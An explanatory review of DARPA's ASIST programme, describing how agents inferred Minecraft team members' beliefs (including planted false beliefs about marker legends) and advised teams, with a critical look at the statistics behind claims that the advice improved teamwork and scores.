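# What DARPA's ASIST programme found about machine theory of mind and AI team advisors

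## What ASIST set out to show and how it tested it

Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) was a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US Department of Defense. It ran from 2019 to about 2023. DARPA paid universities and companies to build agents, which are computer programs that watch a small team and infer what each member knows and intends. In the later experiments, the agents also advised the team by sending it short messages, which ASIST's researchers call "interventions", during a mission. The teams worked in the video game Minecraft, where they searched a damaged building for victims or, in the last experiment, disposed of bombs.

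The programme called the agents' skill at inferring, predicting and advising "artificial social intelligence". Its researchers shortened this to "ASI", but that abbreviation now usually means artificial superintelligence.

The programme began with a call for proposals, DARPA's *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* (2019), which planned 48 months of work for three kinds of contractor. Some would build agents. Others would supply the social science, including hypotheses about teams that they had to register before each experiment. A single contractor would build the test environment and run the evaluations, and DARPA barred it from the other two jobs so that it would not evaluate its own work. DARPA also wanted the agent builders in the working group that designed the test environment, so the separation was incomplete.

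*Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the evaluators' own account, lists six groups that built agents: the University of Arizona, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Southern California, Charles River Analytics, SIFT (Smart Information Flow Technologies), and the firm DOLL working with MIT. Six more teams supplied the social science. Aptima, a company specialising in human performance, led the evaluation with Arizona State University (ASU) and the Center for Open Science.

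ASU's award was about $3 million, according to ASU News' *Testing human teammates in Minecraft* (2020). One of the social-science teams received $1.5 million for October 2019 to December 2023, according to the University of Central Florida's *DARPA ASIST*. The Army Research Office sponsored part of the work, including *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (2023). By late 2021 the evaluators counted 320 people from 31 organisations in the programme.

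### Theory of mind in people and machines

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and intentions to others and use these to predict their actions. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. The best-known test for it in children is the Sally-Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used in 1985. It built on a task that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983.

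A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child followed the story and remembers it. A child who answers the main question by pointing to the box has given the marble's real location. The right answer is the basket, which requires the child to separate where Sally thinks the marble is from where it really is.

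The test depends on Sally having a false belief, one that she acts on but the observer knows is wrong. If she had seen Anne move the marble, a child could answer correctly by pointing at the marble, without considering what Sally believes. Similarly, a program that correctly predicts what a well-informed person will do may have modelled only the person's situation.

Machine theory of mind is a computer system's ability to infer others' mental states, such as their beliefs and goals. The name comes from a 2018 paper by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues, who used meta-learning to train a neural network. They showed it many artificial agents so that it learned to model a new one from a little of its behaviour. The agents moved about in simple two-dimensional grids, and no people took part.

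An older approach uses Bayesian inference. DARPA's programme manager, Joshua Elliott, explained it to bidders with an example in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* (Elliott, 2019). A street has two parking spaces and three food trucks that might fill them, one Lebanese, one Korean and one Mexican. A passer-by walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner of an office building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and comes back to the Korean one. Asked which truck she likes best, most people conclude that she wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be round the corner. A Bayesian program reaches the same conclusion by considering every pairing of a desire with a belief. It scores each pairing by multiplying how plausible it was beforehand by how likely a person with that desire and belief would be to take that walk.

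Elliott complained that such programs needed somebody to construct the street, the person's eyesight and her tastes by hand for each new problem. Two years later, Elliott and Sandberg (2021), in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)*, added that Bayesian models could not handle several conflicting goals at once, and that the neural networks had modelled only a single, non-human agent in a simple setting. ASIST was meant to model first one person and then a team, in a busier setting.

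A team makes the problem harder because its members also have beliefs about one another. An engineer may know that a corridor is blocked and wrongly assume that the medic knows it too, which can waste time even if neither has a false belief about the corridor. Psychologists say that a team has a shared mental model when its members agree on the important things about the task and each other. The programme's web page, DARPA's *ASIST*, lists helping to maintain such models as part of the agents' job. Freeman and colleagues call machine theory of mind, when extended to teams, a "machine theory of teams". The agents were to be coaches. Elliott told bidders that he wanted agents able to take part in teamwork, but not necessarily in the task itself.

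### Three abilities under one name

Huang (2023), reporting the programme's first experiment, defines artificial social intelligence as a program's ability to infer people's mental states, predict their next actions and act appropriately. A system can have one of these abilities without the others.

In the earlier example of the engineer and the blocked corridor, inferring a mental state means concluding that the engineer believes the medic knows about the rubble, while predicting an action means forecasting whether the engineer will clear the corridor next. If engineers nearly always clear the closest rubble, a program may predict this well without inferring what the engineer believes. It may also infer the belief correctly but predict the wrong action, because the engineer was on the way to something more urgent.

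Advising requires more than the other two tasks because the agent has to decide whether to speak, to whom, when and in what words. To do that, it needs some estimate of how the team would act with and without the message. High accuracy on the other two tasks does not provide that estimate.

### The argument in four premises

In slides for their November 2021 talk, Freeman and colleagues wrote out the claim that the programme meant to support. Ideas from social science would shape the agents' machine theory of mind; this would enable the agents to send useful messages; the messages would improve team process, which is how members work together (coordination, error correction and so on); and better process would raise the mission score. They listed measurements for each link, among them whether players complied with messages and whether they trusted the advisor. The case for AI team advisors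 therefore rests on four premises:

1. Agents can infer what team members know and intend.
2. Agents can turn these inferences into timely advice.
3. The advice improves team process and performance.
4. People accept the advice and the advisor.

DARPA attached targets to several of these. Elliott and Sandberg wanted the agents to infer and predict about as well as a human coach. Once the agents began to advise, more than 75% of users were to use the agent and report trusting it, rising to more than 95% in the final phase. Teams were also to adapt to disruptions 30% faster than a purely human team, and later 60% faster. Their list has no target for the mission score.

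An agent can correctly infer what people know and still fail to give useful advice. It gathers evidence about a player's beliefs as the player acts, so in a mission of about fifteen minutes it may become confident too late for a correction to help much. It also has to choose which of the many true things it could tell the team is worth an interruption. Adam Fouse of Aptima, looking back in ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft*, called AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time "a bit limited".

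Timely advice may not help the team if its members were about to do the recommended thing anyway, or if reading the message took more time than it saved. A team's process can also improve without raising its score. For example, a team that shares information better will rescue no more victims if it is limited by how fast its members can carry them.

A team that does better with an advisor may still find it irritating enough to switch off in a job that allowed it. Acceptance is also ambiguous, because it covers both conduct and opinion. Advice can only help if players follow some of it, but a player can follow an advisor she distrusts, or rate one highly after a mission in which she ignored it.

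Success further down the list does not show that the premises above it are true either. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that the interactions in ASIST's studies could be resolved, perhaps even optimally, without theory of mind. If so, a rise in scores would show that the messages were useful, but not that reasoning about minds had produced them. By contrast, Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023) write in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* that the advice rested entirely on the agents' "artificial theory of mind", their term for machine theory of mind. Some of the messages they reproduce do seem to require it, such as one telling a player that he appears to need help with a critical victim and should ask his teammates. Others told the team how many minutes remained, which requires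 no theory of mind. The 2026 paper's objection has less force against the experiment in which the researchers planted false beliefs and asked the agents to find them.

### The four studies

DARPA's evaluators ran passive and active experiments. In the passive ones, the agents watched a team, or a recording of one, and reported their inferences to the researchers. In the active ones, the agents also advised the team.

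| Study | Year | Task | People per team | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Search and rescue | 1 | Observed |
| 2 | 2021 | Search and rescue | 3 | Observed |
| 3 | 2022 | Search and rescue with specialist roles | 3 | Observed and advised |
| 4 | 2023 | Bomb disposal | 3 | Observed and advised |

Study 1 had 57 solo players. Freeman and colleagues analysed 64 teams in Study 2. Elliott and Sandberg give 68, and four additional teams that worked with a human advisor as a rehearsal for Study 3 would account for the difference. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023) reports 113 teams in Study 3. Each team had a medic, an engineer and a transporter, and each player knew something the others did not. Only the engineer, for example, could tell which rooms were likely to collapse. *TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues,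 2026), a reanalysis of the team conversations, lists eight conditions in Study 3: one for each of the six agents, one with a human advisor and one with no advisor. For Study 4, the evaluators changed the task to bomb disposal and used two AI advisors. The ASU Library Research Data Repository holds the data from Studies 2 to 4.

The programme was smaller than the one DARPA advertised. In its call, DARPA had planned six evaluations, with teams of up to ten people, and agents that would help a single person before they helped groups. ASIST's agents instead watched one person, then watched three, then advised three. Elliott and Sandberg attribute the change to early success, which let the programme move sooner to more complex teams. As a result, ASIST never tested advice in the simplest case, where an agent has to keep track of only one person's mind.

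### Why Minecraft, and what the agents could see

In March 2019, before the pandemic, DARPA named a customised Minecraft as an example of a suitable test environment. Microsoft had already released Project Malmo, an open-source version for AI research, and the evaluators built on it. Myke Cohen, a doctoral student on the ASU team, told ASU News that the pandemic had ruled out experiments in person and that Minecraft was popular and easy to customise. Players could take part from home, and the researchers could use Reddit and Discord to recruit people who already knew the controls. This made the sample narrow. In Study 2 the mean age was 22, and 141 of the 192 participants were male.

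The game's more important advantage for testing theory of mind was that the experimenters decided what each player knew. In Study 1 they taught some players what a detector's beeps meant and left others to guess. In Study 2 they gave teammates maps with different parts filled in. When an agent reported what a player knew, the evaluators could therefore check the report against a known answer, which they wouldn't have for a real rescue crew. *Building a Synthetic Task Environment to Support Artificial Social Intelligence Research* (Corral, Tatapudi and colleagues, 2021) describes the rescue task as designed to give agents ample opportunity to make such inferences.

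The game also produced an event stream, a timestamped, machine-readable record of everything the players did, carried on a channel that ASIST's engineers call the "message bus". Whenever a player moved, used a tool or rescued a victim, the software logged what happened, where, and who was involved. In Study 2 the researchers added speech transcripts and data on what was in each player's field of view. An agent connected to the stream did not have to work out from images who each player was or what they were doing, such as whether the medic had started to treat someone.

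In a real workplace, an agent would need cameras, microphones and position trackers, plus software to turn their signals into events, and each of these introduces errors. DARPA had asked for agents that could cope with noisy observations, but it excluded work on new sensors and on services in the physical world. Apart from speech, the data the agents received from the game was almost free of noise. Their accuracy in ASIST is best read as accuracy given near-perfect knowledge of behaviour, and I expect the same agents would do worse on a building site.

 

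The stream also complicates any comparison between agents and people. ASIST used human observers as a benchmark. They made the same inferences as the agents but worked from video of the missions. Huang notes that the observers in Study 1 could not have processed the event records or the players' survey answers in the time available, while the agents used both. Freeman and colleagues also caution that gaps between agents and observers in Study 2 may partly reflect the different data.

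The game could not log conversation as neatly as other parts of teamwork. *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, an account by members of the University of Central Florida team, reports that letting players speak freely was valuable to the social scientists but posed a serious technical problem for the agents. The Study 4 design replaced speech with typed chat and gave players a fixed set of replies to the advisor's messages.

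## Could the agents infer what people knew and predict what they would do?

ASIST tested its first premise in Studies 1 and 2, in which the agents only watched. In Study 1, which used solo players, the agents did better than the human observers. In Study 2, which involved teams and planted false beliefs, the observers did better than every agent.

### Study 1: one player and three kinds of training

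Each of the 57 players searched the building alone in three ten-minute missions. The building held 24 low-risk victims, shown as green blocks, who each took 7.5 seconds to treat and earned 10 points. It also held 10 high-risk victims, shown as yellow blocks, who each took 15 seconds to treat and earned 30 points, but died five minutes into the mission. A yellow victim earned 2 points per second of treatment and a green one about 1.3, so a player who knew the values had reason to look for yellow victims first. When the player reached a door, a detector beeped once if the room held only green victims and twice if it held at least one yellow.

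Huang et al. (2023) taught 19 players both the victims' values and the meaning of the beeps, another 19 only the values, and the last 19 neither. The detector worked for everyone, so only the players' knowledge differed. The training affected the players' scores, which averaged 398, 366 and 342 points respectively.

At three pauses and at the end of each mission, the agents had to report which training a player had received. Whenever a victim came into view, they also had to predict whether the player would rescue it next. Three graduate students who had helped run the experiment made the same judgements from video.

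| | Training condition | Next rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | about 33% | no figure given |
| Human observers | 61.7% | 67.3% |
| Carnegie Mellon's agent | 74.7% | 70.4% |
| Agent 6 (builder not named) | 64% | 76% |
| Arizona's agent | 80% | 96% |

Six groups built agents for Study 1, but only these three agents made inferences comparable to the observers', and the agents' builders supplied the accuracy figures. The observers were also at a disadvantage because they could not replay the video, and Huang et al. counted any victim they missed as a wrong prediction. Because there were more than 10,000 predictions to score, some of the agents' lead probably reflects closer attention more than better insight.

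The 96% for rescue prediction is hard to interpret without knowing how often a guess would be right. Once the yellow victims had died, every rescue had to be a green one, so for half of each mission anyone could name the next victim's type without knowing anything about the player. The observers' reasons for predicting a green victim include that the five-minute mark had passed, which suggests that the scoring covered this easy half. In *Using Features at Multiple Temporal and Spatial Resolutions to Predict Human Behavior*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2022) excluded that half when they tested another Arizona model on the same task, and the model named the next victim's type correctly 88 to 90% of the time. Prediction was therefore good even without the easy half, but 96% may overstate it.

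The score for the training condition has a different weakness, because it is based on what the researchers taught, which may differ from what the player knew. A player who had been told nothing about the beeps could work out their meaning by the second mission, and an agent that detected this might then report the wrong condition. One player with neither kind of training rescued only yellow victims in the first five minutes. An observer concluded that the player had learned the victims' values, but he may only have noticed that the yellow victims would die soon.

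### Study 2: the reversed marker legend

In Study 2 the researchers planted a false belief in each team. The three players carried numbered blocks, which they could leave near doors as signals to one another. Two players had a legend on their screens in which 1 meant "no victim here" and 2 meant "regular victim here". The third player's legend swapped these meanings. Block 3 meant a critical victim in both versions. Nobody told the players that their legends might differ.

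Suppose Red has the majority legend and Blue has the swapped one. Red searches a room, finds nobody and leaves a 1 at the door. Blue arrives later and sees the 1, which in Blue's legend means there is a victim inside. An agent that considers only what is in the room, or what Red meant, will predict that Blue walks past. To predict that Blue goes in, it has to reason from what Blue believes, as a child in the Sally-Anne test has to reason from what Sally believes. If Red had found a victim and left a 2, Blue would have thought the room was empty and might have left the victim there.

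The match with the Sally-Anne test is imperfect. Sally can learn that the marble has moved only by looking for it, whereas Blue can talk to Red and discover the mix-up partway through the mission. Blue might also enter a room for another reason, such as clearing rubble. Blue's belief is false only by the majority's convention, since Red misreads Blue's markers just as badly.

Freeman and colleagues scored the agents and the human observers on four measures, two of which used the markers. For another measure, the researchers gave each player one of three maps, each showing the victims and rubble in a different part of the building.

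| Measure | What the agent had to report | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | The team's points at the end, estimated at minutes 4, 9 and 14 | 0 |
| Map knowledge | Which map each player had, three times per mission | 1/6 |
| Marker meaning | Which legend each player had, three times per mission | 1/3 |
| Room entry | Whether the player with the swapped legend would enter a room that a teammate had marked | 1/2 |

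For predictions of the final score, the researchers divided the typical error by the average team score and subtracted the result from 1. The other three measures are each the share of correct answers. The researchers held back 24 of the 128 missions for testing, so the builders could not train the agents on them.

The observers scored higher than all six agents on all four measures. On average, the observers scored 0.47 above guessing and the agents 0.35. Perfect answers would have scored 1, 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2 above guessing on the four measures, an average of 0.75. If the researchers weighted the measures equally, the observers achieved about 63% of the possible improvement and the agents about 47%. No agent was consistently better than the others.

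The agents lagged furthest behind on marker meaning and room entry, the two measures that involved false beliefs. Beating a coin toss is also a weak test of room-entry predictions. If players entered 80% of the marked rooms, for instance, a program that always predicted entry would be right 80% of the time.

The agents' estimates of the final score and of marker meaning improved during a mission. The score becomes easier to predict as less time remains to earn points, and each new marker gives more evidence about its owner's legend. The agents' inferences about which map each player had did not reliably improve. Other researchers in the programme had found that players often did not use the information on their maps. The agents had to infer beliefs from actions, and a player who ignores her map moves as she would without it, so watching her for longer reveals little about which map she has.

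### What "inferring a belief" meant

Arizona's agent, ToMCAT, used a dynamic Bayes network, a set of variables linked by probabilities and updated over time. Paulo Soares, Adarsh Pyarelal and Kobus Barnard describe the version for the marker test in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*. For each second of the mission, the network estimates whether a player has just noticed a victim, based on what is on the player's screen. It also has variables for the legend each player received and for the legend the team has settled on. The probability that a player will place a particular marker depends on all three.

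An example with invented numbers shows how the inference works. Before the mission, the probability that Blue has the swapped legend is 1/3. Blue then sees a regular victim and puts down a 1. Suppose that players with the swapped legend do this 80% of the time, and players with the majority legend do it by mistake 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Blue has the swapped legend becomes (1/3 × 0.8) ÷ (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2), which is 2/3. A second marker of the same kind raises it to 8/9. ToMCAT makes such calculations for all three players together, using the fact that exactly one of them has the swapped legend.

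The researchers cross-validated ToMCAT on 52 missions, repeatedly training the network on some and testing it on the rest, and it identified the right player 65% of the time. On 12 other missions it scored 41%, while human observers scored 33%, no better than chance. That gap amounts to a single mission, so it is only weak evidence against the ranking that Freeman and colleagues reported.

The University of Southern California's agent used recursive decision models. It kept a set of models, each a mathematical description of a possible player who chooses actions without knowing the full state of the world. The models were recursive because each could contain models of the player's teammates, including their beliefs. The agent compared the real player's behaviour with each model and raised the probability of those that matched. It then judged the player more likely to hold the beliefs included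 in those models.

The agent from DOLL and MIT combined several methods. One was inverse planning, which looks for goals and beliefs that would make a person's actions a sensible plan, as in the food-truck example. For instance, it would make sense for Blue to take a detour to a room marked 1 if Blue wanted points and thought that a 1 marked a victim. SIFT's agent similarly generated several explanations of the players' actions, each attributing beliefs to them, and calculated which was most likely.

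Carnegie Mellon's agent used neural networks, which learn from examples how behaviour relates to belief. *Sequential Theory of Mind Modeling in Team Search and Rescue Tasks*, by Li, Le and colleagues, describes one such model, which infers what players take the markers to mean. A language model first finds the moments when the team talks about markers, on the assumption that players change a marker's meaning only after discussing it. Between those moments, the program counts informative sequences of events, such as a player seeing a regular victim and then placing a 2 marker. A second network uses the counts to choose one of three labels: the majority legend, the swapped legend or some other meaning. The researchers labelled the training examples by hand. On four held-out missions, the model was right 70.5% of the time.

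### Why the two studies ranked people and agents differently

Several things changed between the studies, including the use of speech, and the experiments do not separate their effects. In Study 2 the observers could hear the team talking, and a player who asks whether 1 means a victim nearly reveals the answer. ToMCAT, as Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard describe it, did not use what players said.

In Study 1, what the players said may have misled the observers. During the pauses, the experimenters asked players which type of victim they would save next. Some answered "yellow" but then treated a green victim they came across, because it would be hard to find again. Huang et al. suggest that the observers relied on these answers, while the agents relied mainly on behaviour.

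The questions differed too. Study 1 required thousands of quick predictions about one person, which suits a program because fatigue doesn't affect it. Most of the measures in Study 2 required only three judgements per mission, but these depended on how three people's knowledge combined. In both studies, the agents had the event stream, while the observers had video.

Study 2's scoring is a reason to give it more weight than Study 1. The evaluators tested all six agents on missions that none of the builders could use for training, whereas in Study 1 the builders reported their own agents' accuracy.

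The human benchmark varied with the people who provided it. Li, Le and colleagues recruited observers from Amazon's crowd-work site and used the majority's answer. The observers were right about the markers 58.5% of the time and about the maps only 20.3%, barely better than guessing. The researchers concluded that their neural model had reached human level on the markers. However, they had asked the observers which legend a player started with and the model which meaning the player was currently using, so the two figures measure different things.

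### From accuracy to theory of mind

An agent can predict an action without inferring the belief behind it, as in the example of the engineer and the rubble. Li, Zheng and colleagues, who worked within the programme, wrote in *Human Theory of Mind Inference in Search and Rescue Tasks* that many different models of a player's mind may predict the same action, so an agent can make a correct prediction from a wrong model.

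A program can work out a good deal about a player's strategy from behaviour alone. *Predicting Human Strategies in Simulated Search and Rescue Task* (Jain, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) used 18 missions by eight players to test whether a program could tell who was saving critical victims first and who was treating everyone on sight. Hand-written rules were right 98.8% of the time, compared with 70.7% for a neural network and 65.5% for human observers. One rule raised the probability that a player was saving critical victims first whenever the player ignored a less critical victim. This rule nearly restates the definition of the strategy and involves no inference about what the player believes.

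The same is true of forecasts over a longer period. *Multi-Timescale Modeling of Human Behavior* (Basavaraj, Pyarelal and Carter, 2022) used data from Study 3 to predict what players would do in the next 30 seconds from the previous two minutes. Its network had no variable for beliefs, yet it chose the right label from 11 kinds of behaviour 71% of the time. Random guessing would have scored about 9%, but always guessing the most common label, walking along a corridor, scored 53%. Comparing a model only with chance can therefore make it look much better than it is, and ASIST's rescue and room-entry results lack a comparison with always guessing the most common outcome.

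*Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath, 2025), a later analysis, used only the words that teams spoke. It sorted 222 mission transcripts from Study 3 into eight clusters by topic and found that scores differed between clusters. The first tenth of a transcript was enough to identify its cluster 47% of the time, and the first third 76%. An agent could use this to spot a struggling team early without working out what any member believes. But the result is weaker than a forecast of the score, because the opening of a transcript also helps to determine its cluster, and several clusters mostly separate teams' first missions from their second.

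*Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) had language models play a simplified version of the Study 3 rescue mission. Simulated teammates who could not communicate still rescued all 35 victims and took about as long as those who could (718 steps on average, against 731). Removing their memory raised the average to 1,062 steps. A team seems able to do well at this kind of search while sharing little knowledge, and if so, the score is a poor test of whether anyone is modelling anyone else. This is limited evidence about real teams, though, because the simulated players rated their teamwork lower than the human players had on all six measures, with one of the largest gaps in coordination.

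The marker test results are harder to attribute to simpler methods. An agent cannot learn how Blue will read a 1 from Blue's habits in rooms without markers, and a program that applies one legend to every player will misjudge at least one of them. ToMCAT represents each player's legend separately from the actual state of the room, which is the distinction that the Sally-Anne test requires. This can fairly be called a limited machine theory of mind, though it is also where the agents were furthest behind people.

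The main limitation is that researchers had listed the possible beliefs in advance: three training conditions in Study 1, and three maps and two legends in Study 2. One player in the marker test used block 2 to mark rooms with rubble, a meaning that was not on ToMCAT's list. Because there were no victims nearby, the agent took this as evidence that the player had the swapped legend. Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard acknowledge that outside the laboratory an agent may not know beforehand how people's information differs.

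Players also formed false beliefs that nobody had planted. Li, Zheng and colleagues asked the same eight players to think aloud, and found that remarks about things they might be wrong about, such as which rooms they had searched, rose from 17% in the first half of a mission to 35% in the second. One player had searched every room but could not remember where the last victims were, so he went back to check. A useful advisor would need to catch errors like this, but the four measures in Study 2 did not test for them. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) try to solve this broader problem by estimating what a person believes about a changing environment from what a robot observes.

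Studies 1 and 2 did not measure transfer to a new task either. *Transfer Learning for Human Navigation and Triage Strategies Prediction* (Guo, Jena and colleagues, 2021) found that training a model on one search-and-rescue setting helped it learn another faster and predict more accurately. Those settings differed less than rescue differs from bomb disposal. Freeman and colleagues expected the agents to cope with a change of task if they had modelled general teamwork skills, such as leadership and helping a struggling teammate. What ToMCAT learned about the number 1 placed beside a victim would be of little use in bomb disposal.

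Large language models might avoid some of these limits, since they do not need a researcher to write out the possible beliefs for each task. Researchers now test them in similar settings. *EnactToM* (2026) is a benchmark that tests agents operating in an environment for functional theory of mind, roughly the ability to act on inferences about other minds. *SoMi-ToM* (2025) uses Minecraft videos to test whether models that process images and text can identify what a character is trying to make and what it has done. A model could answer both of these video questions from the materials the character collects, without considering what the character believes, so the old ambiguity remains.

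## Did the advice improve teamwork and scores?

ASIST's agents first advised teams in Study 3. No published result from Study 3 or Study 4 shows that teams with an AI advisor scored higher overall than teams without one. Some evidence suggests that advice changed how teams worked and helped weaker teams, but this evidence comes from small groups.

### Study 3: eight conditions

*Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes how the experimenters divided 113 teams among eight conditions. Fifteen teams had no advisor, 14 had a human advisor, and each of the six AI advisors worked with another 14. Every team played two 17-minute missions. In the first, new rubble fell and blocked part of the building. In the second, the team's shared map went dark for a time.

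The players had to cooperate to score. A victim counted towards the score only after the medic had stabilised him and someone had carried him to the evacuation zone for his type of injury, which only the medic could identify. The medic needed a teammate nearby to stabilise a critical victim, and only the engineer could free a teammate trapped in a collapsed room. The AI advisors could send text to any or all of the three players, but they could not act in the game and had no data on the locations of undiscovered victims or dangers.

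The main result is that teams with a human advisor did not perform significantly better than teams with none. Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) call this surprising and report it in passing in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, a paper about one of the advisors. If a person watching the mission could not raise the score, the task may have left little room for any advisor to do so.

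However, the comparison could have missed a useful effect. With groups of 14 and 15 teams, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.1 standard deviations. The cluster scores that Jalal-Kamali and colleagues tabulate imply an average of about 560 points per mission and a standard deviation of about 155. A human advisor would therefore have had to add around 170 points, or 30%, for the test to be likely to detect the effect.

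The evaluators do not appear to have published a comparison of scores in all eight conditions, although the data are public. Aptima's Adam Fouse told ASU News that having AI as a real-time member of a team was "still in the future".

### The University of Southern California's advisor

Pynadath and colleagues built an advisor that had no information about the rescue task and was designed only to improve teamwork. Thirteen teams used it. It relied on measures calculated by other groups' programs rather than direct observation of the building or the players. These measures included how anxious the players were, how much they trusted one another, who was emerging as a leader and whether joint activities were progressing. The advisor used them to estimate five aspects of team process: coordination, motivation, handling of emotions, tracking of resources, and help between members.

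The advisor chose messages with a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making decisions when the true state is hidden. It assigned probabilities to the five hidden qualities and updated them as new measures arrived. Each kind of message had a trigger, such as a long idle period, and when it occurred, the advisor calculated how much the message should improve team process. The builders set the links in this model by hand, with what they called "significant guesswork". They also built in the assumption that messages help, so the advisor's calculations were not evidence that the messages helped.

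Its teams had the worst mission scores and were the worst at completing tasks they had started. The builders suggest several possible reasons: these teams had generally scored lower on tests of game skill before the missions, the advisor sent the fewest messages, and it had no model of the task. The same teams had the best score for collective effort, ahead even of those with a human advisor, so they may have worked together better without scoring higher on the missions. But when researchers compare this many conditions on several measures, a poor performer can come first on one of them by chance.

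Pynadath and colleagues also compared behaviour before and after each message, which the advisor sent at most once per mission. Ignored requests became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions after the advisor reported that a player had not responded to a teammate's requests. Another message suggested that someone help a player who had at least five unanswered requests, but that situation became less frequent afterwards in only 2 of 20 missions.

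The 12 out of 18 result is weak evidence that the advice worked. When a bad spell triggers a message, things tend to improve afterwards whatever the message contains, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a player typically ignores three requests in five minutes, but sometimes one and sometimes six. If an advisor sends a message whenever the player ignores six, the next five minutes will usually be better, because the player normally ignores fewer. Even without this effect, 18 coin tosses would produce 12 or more heads about 12% of the time.

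The 2 out of 20 is too lopsided to be luck, but the counting method may explain it. A mission starts with no unanswered requests, so the period before anyone has accumulated five is bound to look good. Pynadath and colleagues suggest instead that the message was irrelevant to what the teams were trying to do, since the situation that triggered it barely correlated with the final score. A better test would withhold the message at random half the times its trigger occurred and compare what followed.

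### Which messages went with better scores

Researchers at the University of Central Florida pooled the messages from the six AI advisors and sorted them by content. In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) tested whether teams that received a larger share of one kind of message scored better in their second mission. Their companion paper, *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (2023), examined messages that explicitly described a player's thoughts or intentions.

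| Kind of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Five stabilised victims need transport | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Status update | Three minutes are left | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Motivation | Keep going | 30.2% | −0.24 |
| Explicit statement about a mind | The medic appears to be treating victims regardless of severity | 14.5% | −0.08 by share; −0.29 by count |

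The share of information messages had a correlation of 0.32 with scores, so it accounts for about 10% of their variation. The other measures account for less.

Motivational messages might have done harm because some were frequent and contained nothing the players could use. In one mission, an advisor sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes and congratulated the team on adapting its behaviour 11 times, which together amounts to a message about every 18 seconds.

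Teams that received more statements about minds tended to score lower, but this may be because teams in trouble received more messages. The correlation nearly disappears when the researchers use the share of messages instead of the number. For example, a team that often struggles with critical victims will keep triggering the message that a player seems to need help with one, and will also score badly. If the statements had caused the lower scores, that would be a problem for ASIST, since theory of mind was supposed to make the advice useful.

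A result about marker blocks has the same problem. In their 2023 analysis of individual advisors, Bendell and colleagues found that teams placed fewer markers when more of the messages from the University of Southern California's advisor were about using them (r = −0.60). They took this to mean that the messages reduced marker use, but it is at least as likely that the advisor sent reminders to players who were neglecting their markers.

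The advisors also had different habits, with some relying heavily on motivation and others never using it. A correlation across all the teams may therefore reflect other differences between the advisors. Looking at one advisor at a time avoids this problem but leaves only about 14 teams for each. Among the teams with Charles River Analytics' advisor, the correlation with score was 0.54 for information sharing and −0.56 for motivation. These two results may reflect a single pattern, because an advisor that uses a larger share of its messages for motivation has a smaller share left for information.

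The tests were exploratory, and the pooled ones were one-tailed, so they looked for a correlation in only one direction. For statements about minds, the researchers tested for a positive correlation, did not find one, and then tested the same figures for a negative one. Doubling the reported p-values to allow for both directions still leaves the main results below the usual threshold of 0.05. The number of comparisons is a bigger concern, because with 14 categories of message and several outcomes, a few correlations would pass that threshold by luck. ASIST did not run an experiment that randomly varied what an advisor sent, but the pattern is a reasonable basis for one.

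### Did the advisors change how teams talked?

In *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali and colleagues examined how conversation changed under each advisor in 111 teams. They had sorted Study 3's transcripts into eight topic clusters, which they ranked by average score. They then cut each transcript into tenths, matched each tenth to its closest cluster, and counted how often teams moved from one cluster to another.

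The pattern of moves differed significantly from that of teams with no advisor for all six AI advisors, but not for the human advisor (p = 0.31). This does not establish that the AI advisors disrupted conversation while the human left it alone, because the researchers did not compare the human with the AI advisors directly, and they acknowledge that a larger sample might reveal an effect of the human advisor. Their test also spread about 250 moves per condition over 64 possible pairs of clusters, and it treated successive moves by one team as independent, which can make a difference look more certain than it is.

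The changes were not clearly improvements. After messages from the University of Southern California's advisor, moves to a higher-ranked cluster outnumbered moves to a lower one by 12.5 percentage points. The figure was 5.5 points for the human advisor and slightly negative for the other five AI advisors. However, two of *TRIBE*'s four authors had helped build the Southern California advisor. The teams it advised also had the most missions in the low-ranked clusters, so they had more room to rise.

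Teams with no advisor spent about 78% of their time in the top three clusters, while the averages for advised teams ranged from about 58% to 70%. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues attribute this to stronger teams happening to be in the no-advisor condition. Sixteen of that condition's 28 missions belonged to the top three clusters, compared with nine of 28 for the University of Southern California's advisor.

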